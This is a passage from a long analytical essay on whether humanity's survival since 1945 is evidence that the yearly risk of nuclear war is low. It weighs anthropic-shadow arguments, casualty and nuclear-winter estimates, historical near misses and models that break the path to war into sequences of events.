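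It is hard to see why those years should be excluded. A historian who has never heard of the anthropic shadow is outside Turchin's reference class, so could presumably count all the years of peace. Turchin knows the same facts, and it would be strange if understanding a philosophical argument made those facts less informative.

Turchin also objects to using SIA against the anthropic shadow. Suppose there are 10,000 risky planets, each with a 1 percent chance of surviving, and ten safe planets that are certain to survive. About 100 risky planets will survive along with the ten safe ones, so most survivors will live on risky planets that were lucky.

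This is a good reason not to feel too reassured by survival, but survival still counts in full as evidence of safety. Before taking survival into account, a planet was 1,000 times as likely to be risky as safe. Among survivors, the ratio is only 10 to 1, so survival has changed the odds by a factor of 100. The survivors should still think they were probably lucky, because risky planets were so common. To draw the same conclusion about nuclear war, we would need separate evidence that most worlds like ours are dangerous.

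### Why Thomas would set the dispute aside

Thomas thinks we can estimate risks without first choosing between SSA and SIA, by matching our confidence to the known chances as usual. The difficulty comes from asking what we should have believed before we even knew who we were.

Imagine that Jacob, who was tossing a coin in Thomas's earlier example, has forgotten which person he is. He knows only that he is someone in a world of either ten people or a hundred. Learning that he is Jacob then favours the smaller world by about 10 to 1, since he had a one in ten chance of being Jacob there and a one in a hundred chance in the larger one. If the coin toss affects how many people there are, learning who he is will also change how confident he should be about heads. So he can't always match his confidence in heads to the coin's known chance both before and after he learns that he is Jacob.

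Adopting SIA can make the two match. Thomas instead prefers to require a match only for people who know who they are, and not to worry much about what someone with no idea of their identity should believe.

A couple toss a fair coin to decide whether to have children. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with everyone who ever lives in the reference class, they should think the result that leads to fewer descendants is slightly more likely before they look at the coin. Most people would say the chance is one half.

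Finnveden points out that Thomas is in effect rejecting SSA, so this approach will not satisfy people committed to that rule. But anyone who accepts the approach can get the 90 to 1 in Taylor's model directly from the two chances of survival, without deciding how many other planets there are or which of their inhabitants belong in the reference class.

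## What changes if a nuclear war would have left survivors?

Survival skews the evidence about a danger only if that danger would have left no later observers. A nuclear war that killed a third of humanity would have left the other two-thirds to record it. If wars of that kind had been likely since 1945, people today would probably be looking back on one. No such war has happened, which is ordinary evidence that they were less likely than many people feared.

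Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki described the attacks, which are now part of the historical record. A larger war might have left scattered survivors with no interest in calculating yearly risks, but they would have known it had happened. So the strength of this counterargument depends on how many of the feared wars would have left survivors.

### How many people would have died?

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), written for the Senate by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, considers attacks ranging from one bomb on one city to most of a superpower's arsenal. In the largest attack, on military and economic targets, 70 to 160 million Americans would die, or 35 to 77 percent of the population. The Soviet Union would lose 20 to 40 percent of its people. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knew where people would be when the bombs fell or how well they would be sheltered.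 Deliberately targeting people would kill another 20 to 30 million on each side.

These figures cover only the first 30 days. The agency expected millions more to die later from injuries, hunger, cold and cancer, and it couldn't say whether the economies of the attacked countries would ever recover. But even the highest figures for the two countries total about 265 million deaths, or 6 percent of the people then alive.

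An earlier American war plan would have killed more people. According to *335 Million Dead* (2019), an all-out US attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies in 1962 would have killed 335 million people within 72 hours, about 11 percent of the world's population. That figure excludes deaths from any Soviet retaliation.

Both estimates also leave out *nuclear winter*, which scientists recognised only in the early 1980s. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, blocking sunlight for years and ruining harvests far from the war. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a 2022 study by the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues, which found that the resulting famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

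In the larger of these wars, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each kill 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Three or four years later, the world's main crops yield about 90 percent fewer calories. Using the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, Xia's team calculated that 5.3 billion people would be without food by the end of the second year. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses. Even so, more than a billion people would have enough food to survive, and Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries.

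The true toll could be much lower. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) describes research suggesting that continued trade and a rapid change in food production could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. Other research suggests that a war would badly disrupt trade, so it would be rash to count on this.

The amount of soot is also uncertain, because nobody knows how well modern cities would burn. Estimates range from nuclear winter being impossible to its being guaranteed. A group at the Los Alamos laboratory predicts much milder effects, but Jehn notes that its data and code are hard to obtain. The more pessimistic studies come from a small number of researchers, and many rely on the same climate simulations. Both sides' results need more independent checking.

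The latest official American review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not settle the dispute. Its committee ran no simulations, gave no death toll for any scenario, and had no mandate to study radioactive fallout. It noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has. Its own largest scenario uses 2,000. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists are still divided about the effects on climate. A United Nations scientific panel is due to deliver an assessment in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

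All these death tolls fall far short of extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation concludes that some people would most likely survive even if somebody launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that now exist. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. He also thinks the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

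A nuclear war might still have caused extinction indirectly, if later disasters killed off a weakened population, and the Office of Technology Assessment could not rule out lasting ecological damage. But if extinction took a century, people living in the meantime would know that a war had started it. If the war had happened in 1962, some of them could still be alive today.

### When could a war have ended the species?

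The number of warheads changed enormously over the period in which people made the early forecasts.

| Year | Warheads in the world |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 |
| 1950 | 374 |
| 1963 | 33,977 |
| 1986 | about 70,300 |
| 2025 | more than 12,000 |

The first three figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament group. The 1986 peak is an estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) calculate that governments have built about 125,000 warheads altogether, 97 percent of them in the United States and the Soviet Union and Russia.

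The world had 374 nuclear warheads in 1950, five of them Soviet. None was a hydrogen bomb, and most were at most a few times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Xia's team modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each, which together have several times the explosive power of all the warheads of 1950. In their model, 164 million people die in the attacks and 2.5 billion are left without food, but more than 4 billion can still be fed. The comparison is rough, since the cities of 1950 were different, but it is very hard to see how a war that year could have killed everyone.

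So the anthropic shadow doesn't apply to a nuclear war in the late 1940s or early 1950s. The forecast that war was likely soon covered those same years, so the absence of nuclear war then is sound evidence against it, though weak because the period was short.

The case that a nuclear war could have caused human extinction is strongest for the 1980s. Vermeer's conclusion is about today's stockpile, and the 1986 stockpile was almost six times as large. The cooling would not have been six times as great, though, because the National Academies note that once there is enough smoke in the air, adding more may make little difference to the darkness below.

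### If one war in ten kills everyone

Even if some nuclear wars would have killed everyone, the others would have left people to remember them. If the chance of a nuclear war starting is 5 percent each year, and one in ten such wars would kill everyone, the yearly risk is 4.5 percent for a survivable war and 0.5 percent for an extinction-level one.

If there is no anthropic shadow, our evidence is 81 years without either kind of war. The chance of that is 0.95^81, or 1.6 percent.

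Suppose the shadow is complete, so that the absence of extinction-level wars tells us nothing. We have still observed 81 years without a survivable war, and the chance of that is 0.955^81, or 2.4 percent. So even if we grant defenders of the shadow everything they ask for, someone who believes in a yearly risk of 5 percent must accept that something this unlikely has happened.

The same method shows how deadly nuclear wars would have to be for a complete shadow to make much difference. The last column of this table compares yearly risks of 0.5 percent and 5 percent.

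| Share of nuclear wars that kill everyone | Chance of 81 years without a survivable war, at 5% a year | How strongly the record favours 0.5% over 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 42 to 1 |
| One in ten | 2.4% | 29 to 1 |
| Half | 13% | 6 to 1 |
| Nine in ten | 67% | 1.4 to 1 |
| All | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The shadow weakens the evidence only slightly if one nuclear war in ten kills everyone, and it still leaves odds of 6 to 1 if half of them do. The evidence almost disappears only if nearly every nuclear war causes extinction. The record remains very strong evidence against higher risks. With a complete shadow and one extinction in ten wars, the earlier ratio of 2,250 to 1 in favour of a yearly risk of 1 percent over 10 percent falls only to about 1,000 to 1.

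A believer in the shadow could respond by assuming that a larger share of wars would kill everyone. Under a complete shadow, 81 years without nuclear war are much more probable if that share is nine in ten than if it is one in ten, so the record would seem to support the deadlier view. But the casualty estimates count heavily against that view, especially for the early years. A person would have to believe both that war was likely and that almost any war would have been far worse than Xia's team predicts.

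These calculations also assume that survivable and extinction-level wars have much the same causes, so that evidence about one is evidence about the other. That seems right for a war that starts in the usual way and may or may not escalate. It is less plausible for the cobalt-cased bombs that Bertrand Russell worried about, because eighty-one years without an ordinary nuclear war give us little evidence about whether somebody would build them.

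### Fewer people to look back

A better defense of the anthropic shadow is that a war doesn't have to kill everyone to affect what people are likely to observe, because fewer people live after a terrible war than after a long peace. If you treat yourself as randomly picked from all the people in many possible histories, you are more likely to be in a history with more people.

Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) discusses mutually assured destruction (MAD), the idea that neither superpower will attack because both would be destroyed. Many people think the Cold War showed that MAD works. Others answer that if it had failed, nobody would be alive to observe the failure.

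Kaufman compares this to testing a coin while a demon waits to kill everyone if it lands tails, so people could only observe heads. A demon that killed everyone after only 40 percent of tails would still distort the results. If a fair coin were flipped in 100 worlds, it would land heads in 50, and people would survive tails in another 30, so the survivors in 62.5 percent of the remaining worlds would have seen heads.

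But Kaufman points out that a nuclear war would have left many survivors. Peaceful histories are then over-represented only by the ratio of today's population to what it would be now if there had been a war. The closer the two populations are, the better the evidence that MAD worked. The ratio depends partly on how well the survivors recovered, and after a war in 1962 they would have had more than sixty years to rebuild.

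The philosophy student who compared nuclear peace with the fine-tuning of physics gives a formula for this effect. Let X be the chance that a world has had a nuclear catastrophe, A the average population of worlds that have had one and B the average population of worlds that haven't. The share of people with a catastrophe in their past is:

Y = AX ÷ (AX + B(1 − X))

The student illustrates this with two volcanic islands, one of which erupted recently. That island has 10 inhabitants and the other has 20. Half of the islands have had a recent eruption, but only a third of the islanders live on one that has.

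The student assumes that 5 percent of the population would survive a nuclear war. If half of all worlds have had such a war, about 95 percent of the people now alive live in worlds that haven't. Even if 95 percent of worlds have had one, slightly more than half of the people live in the 5 percent that haven't.

To see how survivors would affect the evidence, we can compare a 90 percent chance that a nuclear war would have happened by now with a 10 percent chance. If there is only one world, peace has a probability of 10 percent on the first hypothesis and 90 percent on the second, so peace favours the lower risk by 9 to 1. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also gives 9 to 1, however many worlds there are.

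The answer changes if there are many worlds and you treat yourself as a random pick from everyone now alive in them. If the chance of war was 90 percent, 69 percent of those people live in peaceful worlds, compared with 99.4 percent if the chance was 10 percent. Finding yourself in a peaceful world therefore favours the 10 percent risk over the 90 percent risk by only about 1.4 to 1.

That small ratio depends heavily on the assumption that 95 percent of people would be missing.

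| People now alive after a war, compared with a peaceful world | How strongly peace favours a 10% chance of war over 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 |
| 5% (the student's assumption) | 1.4 to 1 |
| 20% (roughly the US–Russia war in Xia's model) | 2.7 to 1 |
| 50% | 5.2 to 1 |
| 90% (roughly the deaths expected from the US attack plan of 1962) | 8.3 to 1 |

This way of counting still leaves a good deal of evidence, unless the war would have been close to the worst anyone has modelled. Even on the student's own assumption, it leaves some evidence if the supposed risk is high enough. With a 99 percent chance of war, the student's formula puts only 17 percent of the people now alive in peaceful worlds. The rest would be looking back on a catastrophe, which contradicts the student's claim that the record will always make deterrence look effective, whether it is or not.

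The result also depends on counting only people alive now. The student says the argument still works if people from all periods are included, because if the risk had been high, the average world would have about 0.78 billion people in 2020, not far below the 1 billion who lived in 1820. Finding yourself alive now would therefore not be very surprising.

Peace is much stronger evidence about the risk of war if we include people who lived before the nuclear age. Suppose that 100 billion people lived before then and 8 billion live in each peaceful world today. Lowering the chance of war from 90 percent to 10 percent multiplies the number of people in our position by nine but raises the total number of people by only about 6 percent. Peace then favours the lower risk by about 8.5 to 1, almost as strongly as it would if there were only one world.

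### Do other worlds explain our luck?

The student also claims, more boldly, that many worlds *explain* how we got through the Cold War. The paper treats four dangerous incidents as coin flips, which gives a 6.25 percent chance of surviving all four, and then supposes for the sake of argument that the overall chance of catastrophe before 2020 was 95 percent. Surviving such odds seems to need an explanation if there is only one world, but some worlds were bound to survive if there are enough of them.

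In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described a mistake of this kind, which he called the *inverse gambler's fallacy*. A gambler walks into a room, sees somebody roll a double six and concludes that the dice must have been rolled many times that evening. But the roll had a one in 36 chance of being a double six whether it was the first or the hundredth.

Hacking applied the charge to theories in which universes follow one another in time. In 2000 the philosopher Roger White extended it to universes that exist side by side. Having many universes makes it more likely that *some* universe allows life, but not that *this* one does.

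If our Earth had a 5 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war, that chance was the same whether it was the only Earth or one of a billion. The existence of many other Earths would explain why at least one avoided war, but not why ours did, because the others had no influence on whether a war began here.

Defenders of many universes answer that we could only have found ourselves in a universe that supports life, and that we did not choose this one before knowing whether it would. This reply has some force in cosmology, because nobody existed before the constants of physics took their values. It is weaker for nuclear war, because more than two billion people were already living on this Earth in 1945. Any of them could have asked whether their world would survive the next eighty years, and the existence of other worlds would not have improved its chances.

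The student anticipates part of this by supposing that the worlds were identical until the first atomic test, so nobody in 1945 could have known which one they were in. But each world still had a 5 percent chance, and not knowing which one you are in doesn't raise that chance.

Another problem with using our luck as evidence for other worlds is that the luck needs explaining only if the danger was as great as the student supposes. A much simpler explanation is that the danger was smaller, and the existence of many worlds gives no reason to prefer the larger estimate. The student is only about 60 percent confident that there are many worlds with nuclear deterrence and that most of them have had a catastrophe by now. The student also admits to being unusually sympathetic to many-worlds theories because they believe in *modal realism*, the view that every possible world is as real as our own.

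### Events too small to hide

Selection effects can hide almost none of the smaller nuclear events, because most people would survive them. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an attack on one city the size of Detroit or Leningrad would kill between about 200,000 and 2.5 million people. Ten missiles aimed at oil refineries would kill about 5 million Americans or 1 million Soviet citizens. An attack limited to the other side's nuclear forces could kill up to 20 million Americans, or more than 10 million people in the Soviet Union.

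These would be appalling events, but even the last, if both countries suffered it, would have killed less than 1 percent of the world's population, so nearly as many people would be alive to look back on it as there are now. Suppose we again compare a 90 percent chance with a 10 percent chance, this time for an event that kills 1 percent of the population. Even for someone picked at random from the people now alive across many worlds, the event's absence favours the lower chance by 8.9 to 1.

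Since August 1945, nobody has destroyed a city with a nuclear weapon, no two countries have fought even a limited nuclear exchange, and no weapons accident has caused a nuclear explosion. If large nuclear wars were likely, we might expect some of these smaller events to have happened.

Suppose the yearly risk of a war large enough to leave no one to observe it were 2 percent, and smaller events were twice as likely, at 4 percent a year. Even if we ignore the absence of large wars, the chance of 81 years without a smaller event is only 3.7 percent. If both risks were a tenth as high, that chance would be 72 percent. The absence of smaller events alone therefore favours the lower risks by about 20 to 1.

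A commenter on the student's paper raised a similar objection about accidents. An accidental nuclear explosion in the United States would not always have led to war, because the Americans might have noticed that only one or two bombs had exploded, far from any obvious target, and that one of their own aircraft had been carrying them. If such an accident had been likely, many people would therefore be living in worlds where one had happened without causing a war, and we are not living in such a world.

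The student replied that the United States might have blamed the Soviet Union for such an explosion, and suspected that this was why people find themselves in a world without one. But the student conceded that a single accidental explosion on American soil would significantly change the assessment.

The student's reply works only if nearly every small event would have turned into a catastrophe. Some might have. Xia's team warn that a nuclear war could be very hard to limit once it began, and an explosion during a crisis would be more dangerous than one in a quiet year. But if half of the smaller events had stayed small, the yearly risk of an event that left the world's population almost unchanged would still be 2 percent in the example above, and the chance of 81 years without one would be 19 percent.

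The absence of smaller nuclear events is evidence about the risk of a large war to the extent that they have similar causes. A limited exchange and an all-out war might begin in the same way, so the absence of limited exchanges is a reason to think all-out war less likely. An accidental explosion depends more on how engineers designed a bomb's switches and how crews handled it, so the absence of such explosions is better evidence that the weapons were hard to set off by mistake than that governments were unlikely to use them on purpose.

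## What do near misses add to the bare fact of survival?

Since August 1945 nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis or set one off by accident, but several people may have come close. A *near miss* is an incident or crisis that some people judge had a real chance of leading to nuclear use but did not. Near misses are hard to interpret as evidence because each suggests that war could easily have happened, yet none led to it.

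### Galef's puzzle

Julia Galef described this difficulty to Toby Ord on the podcast Rationally Speaking (2021). She would often have given a single near miss, such as the Cuban missile crisis, about a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. But there were so many near misses that these estimates together made the absence of war look very surprising. This led her to doubt that she could judge such cases at all.

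If there were ten near misses and each had a 25 percent chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all ten without war was 0.75^10, or 5.6 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of getting through all ten was 60 percent. Ten peaceful endings therefore favour a 5 percent risk per near miss over a 25 percent risk by about 11 to 1.

Ord agreed that such estimates may be wrong when they produce very large totals. He thought mistakes like this were very easy to make, and said that hardly anyone had written about how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcomes we already know.

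The blog post *Retrospective forecasting* recommends updating with Bayes' theorem. We can treat Galef's 25 percent as an average over possibilities ranging from nearly harmless crises to very dangerous ones. The prior Beta(1, 3) has that average, and is equivalent to having seen one of four crises end in war. After ten peaceful endings, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 13), and the average falls to 1/14, or about 7 percent.

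With this prior, the chance of ten peaceful endings was 23 percent, so they are not very surprising. Galef could reasonably have given any one of the ten crises a 25 percent chance of war if she had known nothing about the other nine. She would be wrong to keep that figure for all ten after seeing them end peacefully. Someone with detailed evidence that each crisis separately had a 25 percent chance of war could keep the estimate, but would have to accept that the world had been lucky.

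Some of the excess may also come from counting the same danger twice. Galef's other example, a submarine incident, took place during the Cuban missile crisis. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the British research institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use, four of them from October and November 1962. Giving each of those four an independent 25 percent chance of leading to nuclear war implies a 68 percent chance of war that autumn. President Kennedy, one of the more pessimistic people involved, put the odds between one in three and even.

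The puzzle can be explained without a selection effect, although some people who heard the conversation suggested one. A homeowner who gives each cold snap a 25 percent chance of bursting the pipes should also lower that estimate after ten cold snaps without a leak.

A selection effect also could not have hidden a smaller event, such as a single nuclear torpedo fired at sea. Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill implies that surviving a crisis is ordinary evidence, even if the crisis could have killed everybody.

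### What a count of quiet years leaves out

Hellman compares each year to the toss of a weighted coin, where tails means no nuclear war, and points out that we can watch how the coin lands as well as which side comes up. A coin that falls flat on tails every time is probably heavily weighted towards tails, but one that sometimes teeters on its edge first is a reason to worry, even if it has always landed on tails too.

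His example from engineering is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. But its tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that July, a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. People could have learned from the earlier failures that the first two steps of this sequence were common.

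For nuclear war, the simplest version of such a sequence has two steps:

yearly risk = number of dangerous crises per year × chance that such a crisis ends in nuclear war

Years without nuclear war are evidence only about the yearly risk of war, which is roughly how often crises occur multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. A yearly risk of 1 percent could mean one crisis a year with a 1 percent chance of war, or one crisis a century that is certain to end in war. Near misses help distinguish these cases, because each additional one is evidence that crises are common, and its peaceful ending is evidence that they are less dangerous than they look.

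The table shows how the two effects combine, assuming that all crises are equally dangerous and using the same Beta(1, 3) prior. The estimated frequency of crises is their number divided by 81 years.

| Crises since 1945, all ending peacefully | Crises per year | Chance that the next one ends in war | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 20% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 7% | 0.9% |
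| 60 | 0.74 | 1.6% | 1.2% |

So if historians discover a forgotten near miss in the archives, we should become slightly more worried. But each discovery adds less than the last, and with this prior the yearly risk never rises above 1/81, or 1.2 percent, however many they find. A long list of near misses is therefore much less alarming than it would seem if we added up a separate estimate for each.

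Nuclear crises differ in kind. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, sort them by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. The worst of the four resulting types, the "firestorm", combines strong incentives with poor control. Bell and Macdonald think different crises fit different types, and their examples include the Cuban missile crisis and the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. If they are right, a peaceful ending to one type of crisis is only weak evidence about another type.

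### A submarine, a bomber and a false alarm

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow that it would use practice charges, but nobody had told the submarine's crew, who had been out of contact for two days. A crew member, Vadim Orlov, recalled the captain, Valentin Savitsky, saying, "We're going to blast them now!" In the best-known version, Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to let him fire it.

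Baum and colleagues describe disagreements about this story. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo on purpose. He thought the danger was an accident or an equipment fault. Sources also disagree on whether the crew could launch without orders from Moscow. Lewis and colleagues say they could if three senior officers agreed.

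A captain may order a torpedo prepared without meaning to use it. On another submarine, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov gave a similar order mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for hesitating. Hellman suggests that, if the reports are true, 25 percent is not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that B-59 would have used its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire. One remembered outburst is weak evidence for that estimate, but the incident is clearly a reason to think the chance was not negligible.

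The second case was an accident outside any crisis. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs lost a wing, and the bombs fell near Goldsboro, North Carolina. One broke apart on impact. The other stayed largely intact, and five of its six safety devices failed.

Accounts differ on what prevented an explosion. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* quotes one declassified report that credits a single "low voltage switch", and another in which the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, credits "the failure of two wires to cross". The safety system worked in the sense that its last part held. But if a single crash could defeat five devices, they were probably not independent, and the sixth deserves less trust than its designers may have given it.

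In 1955 an American army office set the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident in the United States at 1 in 100,000 a year. If a crash like the one at Goldsboro happened once every ten years, meeting that standard would require the last switch to fail in no more than one in 10,000 such crashes.

Goldsboro is better evidence about the safety of bombs than about the chance of war. An explosion there would have started a war only if American leaders had mistaken it for a Soviet attack or used it as a reason to attack. Lewis and colleagues leave weapons accidents off their list.

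The third case is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre when the satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. His instructions were to report an attack to his superiors at once. But he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not detect trails from the five it had indicated. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later explained that the satellite had probably detected reflected sunlight.

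*The Man Who Saved the World*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, says Petrov may have prevented "all-out nuclear war". *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from PIR Center, a Russian research institute, questions the story, which has been popular in Western media since 1993.

The Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, although the popular story assumes that its leaders would have launched their missiles on a warning alone. Somebody above Petrov might also have spotted the mistake. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, said that the warning system often raised false alarms. These gave the Soviet Union more chances to make a terrible mistake, but also gave commanders good reason to doubt any single warning.

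### Luck or good judgement?

Lewis, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas and their colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. In several of their cases, someone prevented disaster by ignoring instructions. In November 1962, for example, Gervase Cowell, a British intelligence officer in Moscow, received the agreed telephone signal that a Soviet attack was imminent. He correctly guessed that the Russians had arrested the spy who was supposed to send it, and did not pass the warning on to London.

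Scott Sagan, another political scientist, emphasises how often nuclear organisations lose the control they think they have. On the day of the B-59 incident, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and Soviet fighters chased it. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles because their base was on heightened alert. Sagan writes that the only remaining control over those weapons was "the discipline of the individual pilots". The American and Soviet fighters never met.

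*"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and rejects luck as the explanation for humanity's survival. It finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were careful, with rare exceptions, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war and some were very far from it. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), the historian Francis Gavin similarly writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

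Both sides agree that people often behaved sensibly, but they disagree about whether we should have expected it. If almost any officer in Petrov's position would have doubted a five-missile attack, his judgement was a safeguard, even though nobody had written it into the rules. If half of them would have reported an attack, it was lucky that he was on duty. We can't tell which is true from a single case, because we only know what Petrov did.

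A long list of near misses adds a little evidence. If each of Tertrais's 49 incidents had a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through them all was only 0.6 percent. At 1 percent each, it was 61 percent. (This treats the incidents as independent and equally dangerous, which they were not.) So the record supports Tertrais against anyone who thinks most near misses were very close. But 49 incidents in 72 years with a 1 percent chance each would still amount to a yearly risk of about 0.7 percent, which most people would find intolerable.

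*Predicting The Past* (2026) recommends that historians, who always work from incomplete records, test their judgement by predicting what new evidence will show. Doing so here would make the debate less dependent on hindsight. On the luck reading, newly opened archives should tend to make old crises look more dangerous, while on Tertrais's reading they should mostly make them look less dangerous.

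Later evidence has made some near misses look more dangerous and others less so. In 1992 Americans learned that Soviet forces in Cuba in 1962 had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, which most of Kennedy's advisers had favoured at first. In 2002 they learned that the Soviet submarine B-59 had carried a nuclear torpedo during the same crisis. But after the 1973 Arab–Israeli war there were reports that Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had authorised the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons. According to more recent testimony, her defence minister proposed only a demonstration explosion, and she turned him down.

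### Estimates built from sequences of events

Several researchers have tried to calculate the risk by breaking the path to war into steps. Hellman's 2008 model covers a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba:

yearly risk = triggering events per year × chance that one becomes a crisis × chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that this becomes full-scale war

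He took the first two numbers from history. He counted three possible triggers, or about 0.06 a year: the events of 1962, a threat by President Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and a NATO missile defence system in eastern Europe. Only the first became a major crisis, so the second number is one third. Nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, so he could not estimate the other two numbers from history and gave each a range of 10 to 50 percent. The result is a yearly risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. That 25-fold spread comes entirely from the last two numbers, but Baum and colleagues point out that the first two are uncertain as well. With slightly different luck, there might have been one trigger or five.

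In his later chapter, Hellman simplifies the model and raises his estimate to about 1 percent a year, give or take a factor of three. He argues that the risk is unlikely to be below 0.1 percent. A risk of 0.1 percent a year would mean living with nuclear weapons for about a thousand years before war became likely. With one major crisis every 66 years, there would be about 15 crises in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably lead to nuclear war.

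Whether that is right depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who lived through it disagreed widely. Kennedy's range of one in three to even, applied to one crisis every 66 years, gives a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at one in 100, which gives a yearly risk of 0.015 percent. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled that they "didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Hellman replies that none of them knew about the torpedoes or the battlefield weapons. That is a good reason to give more weight to the higher estimates, though we can't tell from it how much more.

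False alarms need a different sequence, which *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) traces up the American chain of command. An alarm automatically starts one conference, which may lead to a second to assess the threat. That may lead to a third to brief the president, who may then decide to launch. The model treats crises separately from calm periods because people are more likely to believe a warning when they already expect an attack.

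There is also historical data on the early steps that could lead to nuclear war. In March 1980, a Soviet training launch led American officials to hold a threat assessment conference. That June, according to Lewis and colleagues, the national security adviser was a minute away from telling President Carter that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way when he learned in a third phone call that no other warning system had detected them. A faulty computer chip had caused the false alarm.

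Nobody knows how often a president who received such a warning would order a launch, which is one reason the model's estimates range so widely.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's 2008 model | US–Russian war growing out of a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war after a false alarm | 0.0001–7% |
| Hellman's later chapter | Any major nuclear war | about 1% (0.3–3%) |
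| Baum and colleagues | Fourteen routes to nuclear war between any states | no estimate |

*Time to nuclear Armageddon* gives the first two ranges. The upper end of the second is 70,000 times the lower, and the years without nuclear war since 1945 rule out a constant risk anywhere near 7 percent. The two methods therefore work better together. The record of survival limits how high the risk could be, and the sequences show where the danger might come from.

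Baum and colleagues (2018) have the broadest model, which divides the routes to war into those where a state knowingly strikes first and those where it wrongly believes that it is already under attack. They also collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but declined to calculate a probability because they thought it would take too much guesswork and probably be badly wrong. That judgement is fair for the last steps of the sequences, where there are no events to count.

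The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) also separates the danger that a conventional war between nuclear powers turns nuclear from the danger that a limited nuclear war becomes an all-out one. It argues that forecasting specific events can help governments manage escalation. People can check forecasts about early steps, such as a border clash, without waiting for a nuclear war.

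### How incidents get onto the list

All of these methods depend on a list of incidents, and nobody has compiled one by a neutral procedure. Governments keep many incidents secret, for security or to avoid embarrassment. Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be only a small share of the total. They found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, but that does not show that none occurred there. The United States and Britain look accident-prone partly because they have released more documents.

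Every hidden near miss also ended without nuclear use, so secrecy does not simply mean that the danger was greater than we think. The forum post *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* shows how easy this is to forget. It uses a ratio from industrial safety research of roughly one accident for every 100 near misses, and its author guesses in the comments that only one nuclear near miss in ten is public.

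A ratio of 1 war per 100 near misses gives a 55 percent chance of no war across the 60 incidents that Baum and colleagues collected. If there were 600 incidents, the chance would be only 0.2 percent. The post concludes that we live in an improbable world if there were many more near misses than we know of. The ratio is much more likely to be wrong. The post also cites other industrial estimates of 1 in 300, 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,000. At 1 in 3,000, the chance of getting through 600 near misses without war is 82 percent.

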